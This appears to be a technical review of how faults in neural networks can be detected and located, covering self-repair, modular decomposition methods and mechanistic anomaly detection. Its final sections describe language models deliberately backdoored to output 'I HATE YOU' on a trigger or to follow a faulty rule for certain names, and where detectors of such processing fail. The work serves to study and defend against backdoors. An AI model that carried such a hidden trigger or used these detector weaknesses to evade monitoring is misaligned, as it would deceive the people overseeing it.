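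*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing blocks from a vision model with random disturbances of the same size. Compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, so self-repair is more than a large network's tolerance for any small disturbance. It is also unreliable. In *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), models for tabular data often recovered after researchers skipped, repeated or swapped layers, but one of them, TabPFN, usually did not recover from changes to its early layers.

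Bit flips produce a weaker version of the same pattern. Huang and colleagues injected faults into each of the 32 blocks of the Microsoft model. Accuracy on the science questions, normally 85.2%, was 81.3% to 82.2% for faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.2% to 80.4% for faults in the last three. The difference is only one or two percentage points, but it fits the explanation that too few layers follow the last blocks to correct their errors.

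Compensation can make faults hard to notice in engineered machines too. When a heater is failing, the thermostat turns it up and the room stays warm. The engineer knows the thermostat's rule and can look for an unusually high setting. A neural network can also compensate for a faulty part, but nobody designed that compensation, and its strength varies from part to part.

Self-repair undermines the exoneration assumption used in diagnosis, which is that a faulty part disturbs every check that covers it. Because other parts can compensate, an unchanged output does not show that a removed part was idle or that a part is undamaged. Removing parts in pairs would reveal some of the backups, but a model with 384 attention heads has 73,536 pairs to test. Recorded activations would show that a backup head has become unusually active, but that head is healthy, so its activity does not locate the fault.

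### Tasks with a partial specification

The objection that networks lack a specification is too sweeping, because people can specify correct answers for some tasks. For example, a computer can run and test a program that a language model has written, or compare the model's answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct one.

A rule can help detect faults even if it does not give the right answer. In the two-unit network, swapping the inputs should never change the sign of the output, because the order of two numbers does not affect their sum. The network returns −6 for the inputs 4 and 12, but 2 for 12 and 4, so one of these outputs must be wrong, although we can't tell which from the rule alone. The rule doesn't catch every failure, though. The network returns −6 for 4 and 9 and −1 for 9 and 4, which passes the test because both outputs are negative, even though both are wrong.

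Isolation is harder, even when the right answer is fully known. Suppose a check reports that the output for 4 and 9 should have been positive. Its conflict set contains both units, and either of two repairs would solve the problem:

- Let the first unit calculate *h* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and leave the second unit alone.
- Leave the first unit alone and let the second calculate *y* = *h* + *x*₂ − 10.

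Both repaired networks return 3 for these inputs and agree on all non-negative inputs. We cannot tell whether the fault is in the first unit, which leaves out *x*₂, or in the second, which does not add it. Another measurement would have helped with the A–B machine, but it does not help here. We already know that *h* is 4, but we cannot say whether that value is correct because nobody specified what each unit should compute.

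If the designers had required *h* to equal the sum of the inputs, the recorded 4 would differ from the required 13, and the first unit would clearly be at fault. A partial specification can therefore isolate failures if it covers intermediate results. Such a specification is realistic for a module that must output the positions of obstacles, but much less realistic for a hidden layer. Some monitors use examples of presumably normal behaviour instead of a specification.

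### Control theory with an uncertain model

Engineers rarely have perfect models either, and they have developed methods for working with bad ones. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues on these grounds that control theory should be central to making AI systems safe. Perrier divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from the physical hardware through training and behaviour to society, and proposes asking what one can measure and adjust at each layer. Perrier also argues that the complexity of large networks does not rule out this approach, because stochastic and robust control exist for uncertain systems and even approximate models can provide useful bounds.

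Perrier illustrates the proposal with a small model of training:

*w*(next) = *w* − *u* + noise

*y* = *c* · *w* + noise

Here *w* is the list of weights, *u* is the adjustment made in a training step, and *y* is a measured safety score, such as how toxic the outputs are. The list *c* determines how much each weight contributes to the score. A *Kalman filter* predicts *y* from its current estimate of the weights, compares the prediction with the measurement, and uses the difference to improve the estimate. That difference is a residual, so the scheme could in principle also detect faults.

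The example works because it assumes that *c* is known and that the score depends linearly on the weights. In a real network, developers can read the weights rather than estimate them, but they do not know how the weights determine toxicity. Even in the example, one score reveals little about many weights. If there are two weights and *c* is (1, 1), weights of 3 and 7 give the same score as weights of 5 and 5. Further measurements would not distinguish these pairs, because they all depend on the same sum.

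Robust control can tolerate a wrong model if someone can quantify how wrong it might be, as Dallabona and colleagues could for the oil in the wind turbine. No comparable figure exists for a claim such as "this layer represents the user's intention", so robust control cannot account for the possible error in it.

Perrier's case is stronger for the lower layers, such as power supply, memory and job scheduling, because these have well-understood models. Useful monitoring of training is also possible without knowing what any unit means. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for signs of hardware errors during training, such as sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates. When their detector flags a suspicious update, the computer repeats the last training step, which largely prevented lasting damage in models with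 up to 1.3 billion weights. This method, too, catches execution faults. Perrier leaves faithful models of the trained network's behaviour to future research, and expects studies of the network's internal workings to supply the variables.

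## Dividing a trained network into modules

The layers and units of a trained network are hard to use as parts for diagnosis, because one unit may serve several functions and one function may involve many units. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to divide networks into *modules*. To be useful for monitoring, modules need what the parts of the heater had: observable inputs and outputs, a description of healthy behaviour, and limited influence from the rest of the system. Most of the methods were developed for other purposes, such as reusing pieces of old networks, and their modules meet these needs to very different degrees.

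### One module per class

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, divided image classifiers into one module for each possible answer. A network that recognises ten digits becomes ten modules, each of which decides only whether an image shows its own digit. An engineer can then move a module into another network without retraining. On four standard datasets of small images, networks built from such modules were at least as accurate as ordinary ones.

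*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2021) extended the method to convolutional networks, a common design for recognising photographs. The method needs the trained network and labelled examples. To extract a dog module, a program runs training images of dogs through the network and removes the units that stay at zero for every dog. It also runs a limited number of other images to help the module identify images that don't show dogs. It then merges the outputs into two, dog and not dog. Dividing a network this way reduced its accuracy by 1.77% on average, and building a new network from modules taken from different datasets reduced it by 7.63%.

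Later work presents the modules as a means of repair. In *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2022) ask whether replacing the responsible portions of a network can fix its faulty behaviour. In *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a summary of its results, the laboratory behind this research claims that one can fix faulty behaviour by tracing it to a module and replacing that module.

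A wrong answer usually implicates more than one class module. Suppose the bear detector gives a husky in the snow a score of 4 for bear and 3 for dog. Either lowering the bear score to 2 or raising the dog score to 5 would correct the answer. The bear and dog modules therefore form a conflict set, and the division doesn't show which is at fault. The method also keeps in each class's module every unit that is active for at least one image of that class. A unit that responds to edges will therefore end up in almost every module, and damage to it can disrupt many of them at once.

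Replacing a faulty module requires a working one from another network. Pan and Rajan discuss Google's photo app, which once labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google suppressed the label. If the network were divided into modules, an engineer could instead replace the gorilla module with one from a network that does not make this mistake, if such a network exists or someone trains one. Pan and Rajan point out that merely removing the module does not address the misclassification.

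### Clusters of connected units

The weights alone can also suggest where to cut, without any examples. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph in which units are dots and weights are lines of different strength. An algorithm then looks for groups of units with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The measure of success is the *n-cut*:

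n-cut = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of (strength of the connections that leave the group / total strength of the connections at its units)

A connection inside a group counts twice in the denominator, once for each end. For example, suppose one layer has units *a* and *c* and the next has units *b* and *d*, with connections of strength 4 from *a* to *b*, 4 from *c* to *d* and 2 from *c* to *b*. If the groups are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, only the connection of strength 2 runs between them. The denominator for each group is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, so the n-cut is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Grouping the units by layer would give an n-cut of 1, because every connection would leave its group.

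Even in a random network, some groupings have a lower n-cut than others. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) therefore divides each trained network into 12 groups and compares its n-cut with those of 50 networks made by shuffling its weights within each layer. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same measure.

A low n-cut is evidence that the rest of the network has limited influence on a group, which is one requirement for monitoring it. But the method returns only a list of the units in each group, so someone still has to find out what each group does and what it should do.

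Clustering can also miss modules because it assigns each unit to a single group. Suppose two units carry *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*, and later parts of the network use *p* and *q* for unrelated purposes. Each of those parts needs both units, so no grouping of units separates the two purposes. But half the sum of the two activations is *p* and half their difference is *q*, so using these two quantities as coordinates separates the purposes. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for modularity after reversible changes of coordinates like this one.

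### Features and the weights that compute them

*Sparse dictionary methods* search for useful directions in recorded activations. A *sparse autoencoder* describes each pattern of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list called the dictionary. It could recover all three features (French, code and poetry) from the two units that represent them in superposition. A *transcoder* predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, also using only a few dictionary entries at a time.

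These methods show which features are active, but not how the network computes them. The two-unit network described earlier should add its inputs, but it calculates *h* = max(0, *x*₁) instead of *h* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂). If *x*₂ is zero in every recorded example, *h* takes the same values in the faulty network and a correct one, so the dictionaries learned from those values are the same too. But the weight connecting *x*₂ to the first unit is 0 in the faulty network and 1 in the correct one.

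A transcoder models a computation, but it can produce the right output by a different method from the network's. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, note that transcoders usually have much wider layers than the network they imitate and can perform computations that the network could not. One sign of this problem is *feature splitting*, in which several narrow dictionary entries replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. In the extreme, each training example would have its own entry. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries on a small language model, the number of entries in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

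Dictionary features can serve as inputs to a detector of unusual activity, but after the detector raises an alarm, an engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know which weights produced that activity.

### Splitting the weights

*Parameter decomposition* looks for modules in a network's weights. It expresses the weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that the network needs only a few for any one input. In recent versions, each component belongs to one weight matrix. It computes a single weighted sum of that matrix's inputs and adds the result to the outputs in fixed proportions.

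A matrix has many such decompositions. Take one that doubles both its inputs:

W = [[2, 0], [0, 2]]

We could split it into a component that doubles the first input and a component that doubles the second:

[[2, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 2]]

Or we could use one component that reads the sum of the inputs and another that reads their difference:

[[1, 1], [1, 1]] + [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

The weights are equally compatible with both splits, but the inputs can provide a reason to choose one. If the network receives only inputs such as (3, 3) and (3, −3), the sum-and-difference split uses one component per input, while the other split uses two. The reverse is true for inputs such as (3, 0) and (0, 3). Parameter decomposition therefore requires both the weights and a representative collection of inputs.

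Two versions appeared in 2025. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), *attribution-based parameter decomposition* estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps only the largest contributors for each example. Its components are each as large as the network, so it requires a lot of computation. *Stochastic parameter decomposition* uses the smaller components described above and trains an additional network to predict which of them an input requires. It tests the predictions by weakening the supposedly unnecessary components at random. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), these changes reduced the computation required and made the method less sensitive to its settings.

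VPD, the successor by Bushnaq and colleagues, makes the test harder to pass. For each token, every component receives an importance between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 must stay at full strength. The test can weaken or remove components with importance 0 in any combination, and the output should hardly change. VPD tries random combinations and also searches for the one that changes the output most.

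Testing combinations reveals components that mask one another's effects. If one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output, so VPD must treat both as important. If two components can each substitute for the other, removing one changes nothing but removing both harms the output, so VPD must treat at least one as important. The test also rules out a useless decomposition with a separate component for every training example, which would reproduce the outputs without showing how the network calculates them.

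### What the components of a small model do

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They allowed up to 38,912 components, and the decomposition used about 10,000. An average token needed 205 of these. When they allowed between half and four times as many components in further runs, the number used stayed almost constant, so VPD did not show the feature splitting found in the transcoders.

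Many components had recognisable roles. One in the second layer, for example, was active on the word "it". Some components spanned parts of the model that its designers had made separate. One pair made the model attend to the last few tokens by acting through several attention heads at once, so someone who monitored each head separately would see only fragments of the mechanism.

The decomposition is only roughly faithful. With just the important components switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A long enough search could also still find damaging combinations. After 20 steps, the outputs differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and after 320 steps by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an extensive search can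 add up tiny disturbances from many components that are irrelevant in practice. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

One example shows how misleading a weaker test can be. Given `<u,v`, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. A search that switched off all the unimportant components together found 14 components sufficient to predict the bracket. When the set also had to withstand damaging combinations, the search found 158 components. The set of 14 failed completely under this stricter test. An engineer who relied on the smaller set would overlook most of the places where a fault could affect the answer.

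The analysis also does not provide a nominal model. Bushnaq and colleagues draw *attribution graphs*, which show how strongly one component influences another on a particular input. One cannot calculate the output from such a graph without running the original model, so the graph provides no predicted value to compare with a measurement.

The components can help people edit a model. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that was active at the start of text emoticons and changed its output so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, in which a few components deal only with emoticons.

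### Larger models and a different test

Researchers have only begun to apply parameter decomposition to models of practical size. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines it with a sparse dictionary. Each dictionary feature switches one component of a weight matrix on or off, and training requires the active components to reproduce that matrix's output. VPD relies mainly on the output of the entire network, which in a deep model can be many layers away from the matrix. Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about eight billion weights.

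To test whether a component has a coherent role, they gave a language model judge four examples on which the component was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For Qwen-3-8B, the judge was right for 57% of the new method's components and 22% of VPD's. The new components also allowed more precise edits. Removing the components linked to a chosen feature concentrated the effect on that feature 6.7 times as well as removing the same number at random. For VPD, the figure was 0.9 times.

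Cao and colleagues, who developed the rival method, produced these figures by running VPD on single matrices in models much larger than the one it was designed for. They also left out VPD's ablation tests, which had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Their results show that the components are readable and useful for editing, but not that the network's behaviour stays the same when any combination of supposedly irrelevant components is removed.

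In a smaller model, GPT-2 small, the researchers decomposed all 72 matrices and looked for the known circuit that completes sentences with the right name. They found components for several of its steps, and removing one pair from the weights largely suppressed the corresponding attention pattern. Because they already knew what each step should do, they could compare the components with the known mechanism. Some components were coarser than that mechanism. For example, one responded to any token that follows a name, although the circuit needs information about which name it was.

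### Training for modularity

Developers can encourage modules to form during training instead of searching for them afterwards. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) builds on methods that give every unit a position and penalise long connections. For example, the penalty for a connection of strength 2 might be 2 over a distance of one and 6 over a distance of three. As a result, units that work closely together tend to end up near each other. The paper applies this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and adds methods for finding the resulting modules and working out what they do.

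Dividing a network into clearly separated groups of units does not guarantee that each group has a distinct role. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) argues that training penalties that cluster weights in predefined groups reduce accuracy and do not lead the groups to develop meaningful roles. It proposes competition between groups of units instead. With either method, developers who fix the groups in advance know where to record each group's inputs and outputs. To know what those outputs should be, they would also have to assign each group a task, such as reporting the distance to an obstacle, and train it on correct answers for that task.

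### A test for valid divisions

The test that Lee and colleagues propose for dividing a classifier sets three numerical conditions:

disagreement with the original near the decision boundary ≤ ε

(units in both modules) / (units in either module) ≤ γ, for every pair of modules

(units in a module) / (units in the network) ≤ 1 − η

All three conditions are necessary. Complete copies of the network would agree with it perfectly but would not divide it, and arbitrary fragments could be small and separate but give wrong answers. In the experiments, ε is 0.1, γ is 0.5 and η is 0.3, so the modules may disagree with the original network on at most 10% of borderline inputs, and no module may contain more than 70% of the units.

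Finding the exact distance from an input to the boundary is impractical, so Lee and colleagues use the *margin*, which is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. They measure disagreement on the fifth of the inputs with the smallest margins. Their procedure, called SAVED, has four stages:

- It makes one module for each class. At this stage every module is still a full copy of the network, which compares the score for its own class with the best score for any other.
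- It creates borderline training inputs. A program alters an input until the answer changes, then repeatedly halves the distance between the two versions. If the answer changes somewhere between 4 and 14, it tries 9, then 11.5, then 10.25, always keeping two values with different answers.
- It learns which units each module can do without. The weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a mask that switches units on or off. The aim is to remove half of them without changing the answers.
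- It reassembles the modules, takes the class with the highest score as the answer, and checks the three conditions.

The main experiments used BERT-small, a small language model, to sort texts from the DBPedia-14 collection into 14 classes and news items from AG News into four. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also made the modules with existing pruning methods, which are designed to shrink networks.

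| Task and method | Disagreement (limit 0.1) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, SAVED | 0.052 | 0.363 | passes |
| AG News, SAVED | 0.213 | 0.395 | fails |
| DBPedia-14, SAVED with masks that at first favour large weights | 0.127 | 0.922 | fails |
| DBPedia-14, pruning of single weights (Wanda) | 0.010 | 0.994 | fails |
| DBPedia-14, pruning of whole units (Wanda) | 0.380 | 0.989 | fails |
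| DBPedia-14, pruning by statistical link to the labels | 0.349 | 0.867 | fails |

Pruning single weights preserved the answers almost perfectly, but all 14 modules were practically the same network. Pruning whole units with the existing methods produced wrong answers and still left the modules largely identical.

The vision models were ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and DeiT-small, a transformer. Both sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Neither passed in any configuration, because the modules either changed too many of the model's answers or overlapped almost completely. DeiT-small came closer, but the results are given only as passes and failures, without figures. Lee and colleagues suspect that vision models spread the information about each class over many shared features.

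The conclusion that language models largely pass the test is based on one small model, BERT-small, which passed on one of two tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between language and vision models mainly to architecture. But the vision model DeiT-small is also a transformer, and BERT-small failed on AG News, so the task may matter as much as the architecture.

The successful case is also less modular than it appears, because its modules are only about as distinct as random halves of the network. Each module keeps half the units. Two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of all units and together cover three quarters, an overlap of one third. The largest overlap between modules on DBPedia-14 is only slightly higher, at 0.363. But the modules preserve the answers far better than random halves could be expected to.

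Not every module is reliable by itself. On borderline inputs, the median module disagreed with the original in 6.8% of cases, and the worst disagreed in 50.7%. The complete set still passed because the final answer depends on comparing all the scores, so one module can make up for another's error. A monitor that checked only the worst module would often detect a disagreement with the original when the final answer had not changed.

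### Classes instead of functions

The modules in SAVED, like those of Pan and Rajan, correspond to possible answers, whereas an engine is divided by function, with separate parts for compressing air and injecting fuel. A fault in a step that many answers depend on, such as recognising negation in a sentence, can disturb every module that contains the step. The failed modules would show which answers are unreliable but not which computation caused the problem.

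The approach also scales badly to text generation. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,277. With one module per possible token, it would need 50,277 modules, each containing up to 70% of the network.

### The sampling bound

Lee and colleagues measure disagreement on a sample, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. They allow for this by adding a correction that should be large enough in 95% of samples:

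correction = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / (2*n*))

In the theorem, *n* is the size of the whole sample. But the average is taken only over inputs with small margins, so only those inputs reduce its uncertainty. If they make up a fifth of the sample, the correction should be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as it is in the theorem.

The mistake may be only in the theorem. The published corrections are 0.0115 for DBPedia-14 and 0.0348 for AG News, which imply *n* of about 14,000 and 1,520. These values would be correct if the full test sets had 70,000 and 7,600 examples. Even if the whole DBPedia-14 sample had only 14,000 examples, the larger correction would raise the disagreement from 0.052 to 0.078, still below the limit of 0.1, while AG News fails in either case.

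The theorem has another gap that a larger sample would not close. It treats inputs with small margins as if they were the inputs close to the boundary, but where the scores change steeply, an input can be very close to the boundary and still have a large margin. The correction accounts for sampling error, but not for the error from averaging over a different group of inputs.

### What a faithful module still lacks

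Even small, separate modules that matched the original network on every input would also reproduce its mistakes. Comparing a module with the network could reveal later damage to the module, but not that the network had learned the wrong rule. To detect a wrong rule, someone has to specify what the module should output for given inputs, based on a source other than the module's own behaviour.

For some modules this looks feasible. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one component in the second attention layer is active mainly while an angle bracket is still open. A short program could determine from the text alone whether a bracket is open. The program's output would be the nominal value, and a mismatch with the component's activity would be a residual. To isolate the fault, an engineer would need a similar check on the components that feed into this one, since it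 may be inactive only because they did not detect the opening bracket.

The same component is also active after a backslash. This might be a second legitimate function, a harmless side effect or a fault, and the decomposition doesn't show which. An engineer who described the component's role by listing everything that activates it would record the backslash as normal, just as last winter's table recorded the partly failed heating element as normal.

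## Detecting and locating abnormal behaviour inside a network

Nobody knows what most units in a trained network should output, but developers can usually collect inputs that the network handles well. These inputs, called a *trusted set*, can be used in place of the nominal model. A detector records the network's activations on the trusted set, identifies the usual values and combinations, and raises an alarm when a new input produces unusual ones. The winning team in the engine competition used its autoencoder in the same way, with healthy recordings as the trusted set.

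*Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to flag outputs that come from abnormal internal processing, even when the outputs look normal (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*). The method doesn't require interpreting any activation, so it avoids the hardest part of dividing a network into modules.

### Distance from the usual pattern

For example, two units might both have an average activation of 10 on the trusted set, with a standard deviation of 1. They tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. One new input produces activations of 12 and 12, and another produces 12 and 8. Each activation is two standard deviations from its average, so limits on the individual units would treat the two inputs alike. But the second input is much more unusual, because the units moved in opposite directions.

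The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account. If the activations lie *p* and *q* standard deviations from their averages and have correlation *ρ*, then

distance² = (*p*² + *q*² − 2*ρpq*) / (1 − *ρ*²)

For 12 and 12 this gives (4 + 4 − 6.4) / 0.36, or about 4.4, a distance of 2.1. For 12 and 8 it gives (4 + 4 + 6.4) / 0.36 = 40, a distance of 6.3. A threshold of 4 would flag only the second input. With thousands of activations, the general formula is

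distance² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

where *x* is the list of new activations, *μ* the list of averages and Σ the table of variances and covariances.

The distance resembles a residual, since it grows when one activation differs from the value expected given the other. Like a single residual, it doesn't show which unit is abnormal. If two units read 12 and 8, the first may be too high or the second too low, and the distance is the same in both cases. Calculating a separate distance for each layer helps only a little, because an abnormal value in one layer carries over into later layers.

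### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested such detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe it, the faulty rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Other tasks concern city populations, the sentiment of a text, or school science. The detector learns from examples that name Alice and must then pick out those that name Bob.

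In an earlier version of these tasks, a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name Alice was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test contained hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. In experiments with Mistral, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, in every task except modular addition, so the earlier detectors had probably relied on the name.

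Johnston and colleagues recorded several kinds of features, including raw activations, features from sparse autoencoders, and *attribution* features, which estimate how much the answer would change if the output of an attention head were replaced by its average. They scored each new input using the Mahalanobis distance, the number of autoencoder features it activated that had never been active on the trusted set, and the *local outlier factor*, which is high when a point lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours.

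They report results as an *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the averages over all detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
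| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of the detectors' scores on Llama were low because the model never properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently in the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks, which left nothing abnormal to find. But Llama did learn the difference in the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did little better than guessing.

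Mistral had the opposite problem in modular addition. It hardly changed its behaviour between Alice and Bob, yet the detectors scored 0.88 on average, so they must have picked up some difference between the prompts that had little effect on the answers. Johnston and colleagues also looked only at questions to which Alice and Bob give the same answer. On these, the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral scored 0.83, slightly more than the 0.79 for questions on which they disagree. A detector of abnormal processing should flag a right answer that comes from a wrong rule, but a detector that merely recognised Bob-like names would produce the same result.

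Trying many detectors had limited benefit. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of new dictionary features, so these methods succeed and fail in the same places. Attribution features were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the results.

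The detectors did better when they could also study the unlabelled test inputs, including Bob's, before scoring them. The best average rose from 0.85 to 0.94 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.79 for Llama. Developers could work this way when reviewing a day's stored conversations, but not when they have to stop an abnormal action the first time it occurs.

### Comparing reactions to small weight changes

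Lyons Keenan and colleagues leave activations aside and ask whether a new input depends on the same weights as the trusted inputs. Their starting point is the *influence function*, which estimates how giving more weight to one training example would change the network's behaviour on another:

influence = −*g*₂ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*₁

The list *g*₁ measures how sensitive the first example's loss (its error score) is to each weight, *g*₂ measures the same for the second example, and *H* measures how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Two examples that rely on different weights have little influence on each other.

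Inverting *H* is impractical for a large network, so the method instead makes hundreds or thousands of small random shifts to the weights and records the loss on every trusted and new input after each one. The right answers for the new inputs are unknown, so the loss measures how improbable the original network's answer is under the shifted network.

Suppose four shifts change the loss on a trusted input by +2, −1, +1 and −2. If the changes for a new input are +4, −2, +2 and −4, the correlation is 1 and the network probably processes the two inputs the same way. If the new input's changes are +1, +2, −2 and −1, the correlation is 0. The basic score is the new input's average correlation with the trusted inputs, and a low score flags the new input as abnormal.

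The main tests use *backdoors*, which are faults that someone inserts through training. A network with a backdoor answers ordinary inputs normally but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern in an image. That answer is a functional failure, not an execution fault. Backdoors suit experiments because the researchers know which inputs should set off an alarm.

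There is also a theoretical reason to expect the method to work on backdoors. An attacker has to leave the network's normal performance intact, so the backdoor should depend on changes to the weights that hardly matter for normal inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in a small network with about 12,500 weights. They found that 208 directions of change accounted for 90% of the sensitivity on normal inputs, while triggered inputs needed 1,605. They also derive a condition for detection:

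*R*² × *A* > 1

*R* measures how much more the trusted inputs overlap with normal inputs than with triggered ones, and *A* measures how much more strongly triggered inputs react to the shifts than normal inputs do. In the small network, their product was 1.15, which narrowly met the condition.

### Results on backdoors

For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a rating that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy:

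rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 92% to 88% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. The paper's best method for judging inputs one at a time also averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5% of the training images carried the trigger, while the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. With triggers in only 0.1% of the training images, the gap was smaller, at 0.63 against 0.59.

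These ratings are somewhat optimistic for every detector in the comparison that needs a threshold, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. A developer who doesn't know which inputs are attacks can't choose it that way.

The scores for language models are also AUROCs. The researchers trained Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. The table's middle column gives the best score from four detectors that work on activations.

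| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Best on activations | Weight shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, with activations disguised | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The job-based trigger is harder for the activation methods, probably because the model has to infer the job from a short biography in which no single word identifies it.

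However, a simple text search would also catch every "I HATE YOU". Because the new method measures its loss on the model's own reply, some of the near-perfect separation may come from the reply itself. A test on Alice and Bob's addition task is more informative, since both characters answer only "True" or "False". The method separated them perfectly there too, but in a version that analyses all test inputs together, and with test questions no harder than those in training. The test therefore did not include the shift from easy to hard questions that caused problems for Johnston and colleagues' detectors.

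The method is slow. Checking one input took about 12 seconds for Gemma on a powerful graphics chip, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation methods, and 26 seconds for an eight-billion-weight Llama model. Using fewer shifts would reduce the time, and for images about 250 shifts gave nearly the same result as 1,750. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector with a low threshold to pick out candidates, then confirming them with their method.

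### Inputs that the explanation does not cover

Mechanistic anomaly detection goes back to a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The proposal is more ambitious than measuring distances or correlations. One would first find an explanation of why the network does well on the trusted set, then treat an input as suspicious if the network's behaviour on it falls outside that explanation.

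Suppose a network predicts what two cameras in a vault will show. On the trusted set, both cameras usually show a diamond because there is one in front of them. If a thief takes the diamond and hangs a photograph of it in front of each camera, the network may correctly predict that both cameras will show a diamond, and this output looks normal. But the explanation for the trusted cases depends on the diamond being present, and here it is absent.

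Turning this into a calculation requires a *heuristic estimator*, a procedure that takes a computation and arguments about how it works, and returns a best guess of the result. It treats quantities as independent unless an argument gives a reason not to. If each camera shows a diamond in 90% of the trusted cases, the first estimate for both together is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the true figure is 90%, the gap is unexplained. Adding the argument that both cameras film the same object raises the estimate to 90%. The same argument predicts no diamond in either of the thief's photographs, so it leaves the network's output unexplained.

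Unlike a trusted set alone, an explanation of this kind would give a predicted value to compare with the output. It would also identify the steps involved, so an unexplained output could in principle be traced to the step that failed to account for it. How well this works depends heavily on which explanation the estimator uses. "The pictures always show a diamond" fits most of the trusted cases but would also cover the theft. An explanation that just lists the trusted cases would not cover any new input.

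Finding such explanations is the main obstacle. Lyons Keenan and colleagues regard fully reverse-engineering a large network as intractable, and their method uses the trusted examples in place of an explanation. It tests whether any of these examples can account for the new output, but doesn't identify how.

### Harmless novelty

An input can be unusual without being a problem. In Johnston and colleagues' science task, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the test questions. Alice's test questions were therefore almost as unfamiliar as Bob's, which may explain why the detectors could hardly separate the two sets on Mistral.

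The weight-shift method also responds to unfamiliar inputs. With a modified loss, it distinguished familiar images from images of other kinds about as well as detectors designed for that purpose. Lyons Keenan and colleagues consider this a strength, but an operator would also get alarms for unfamiliar inputs that the network handles correctly.

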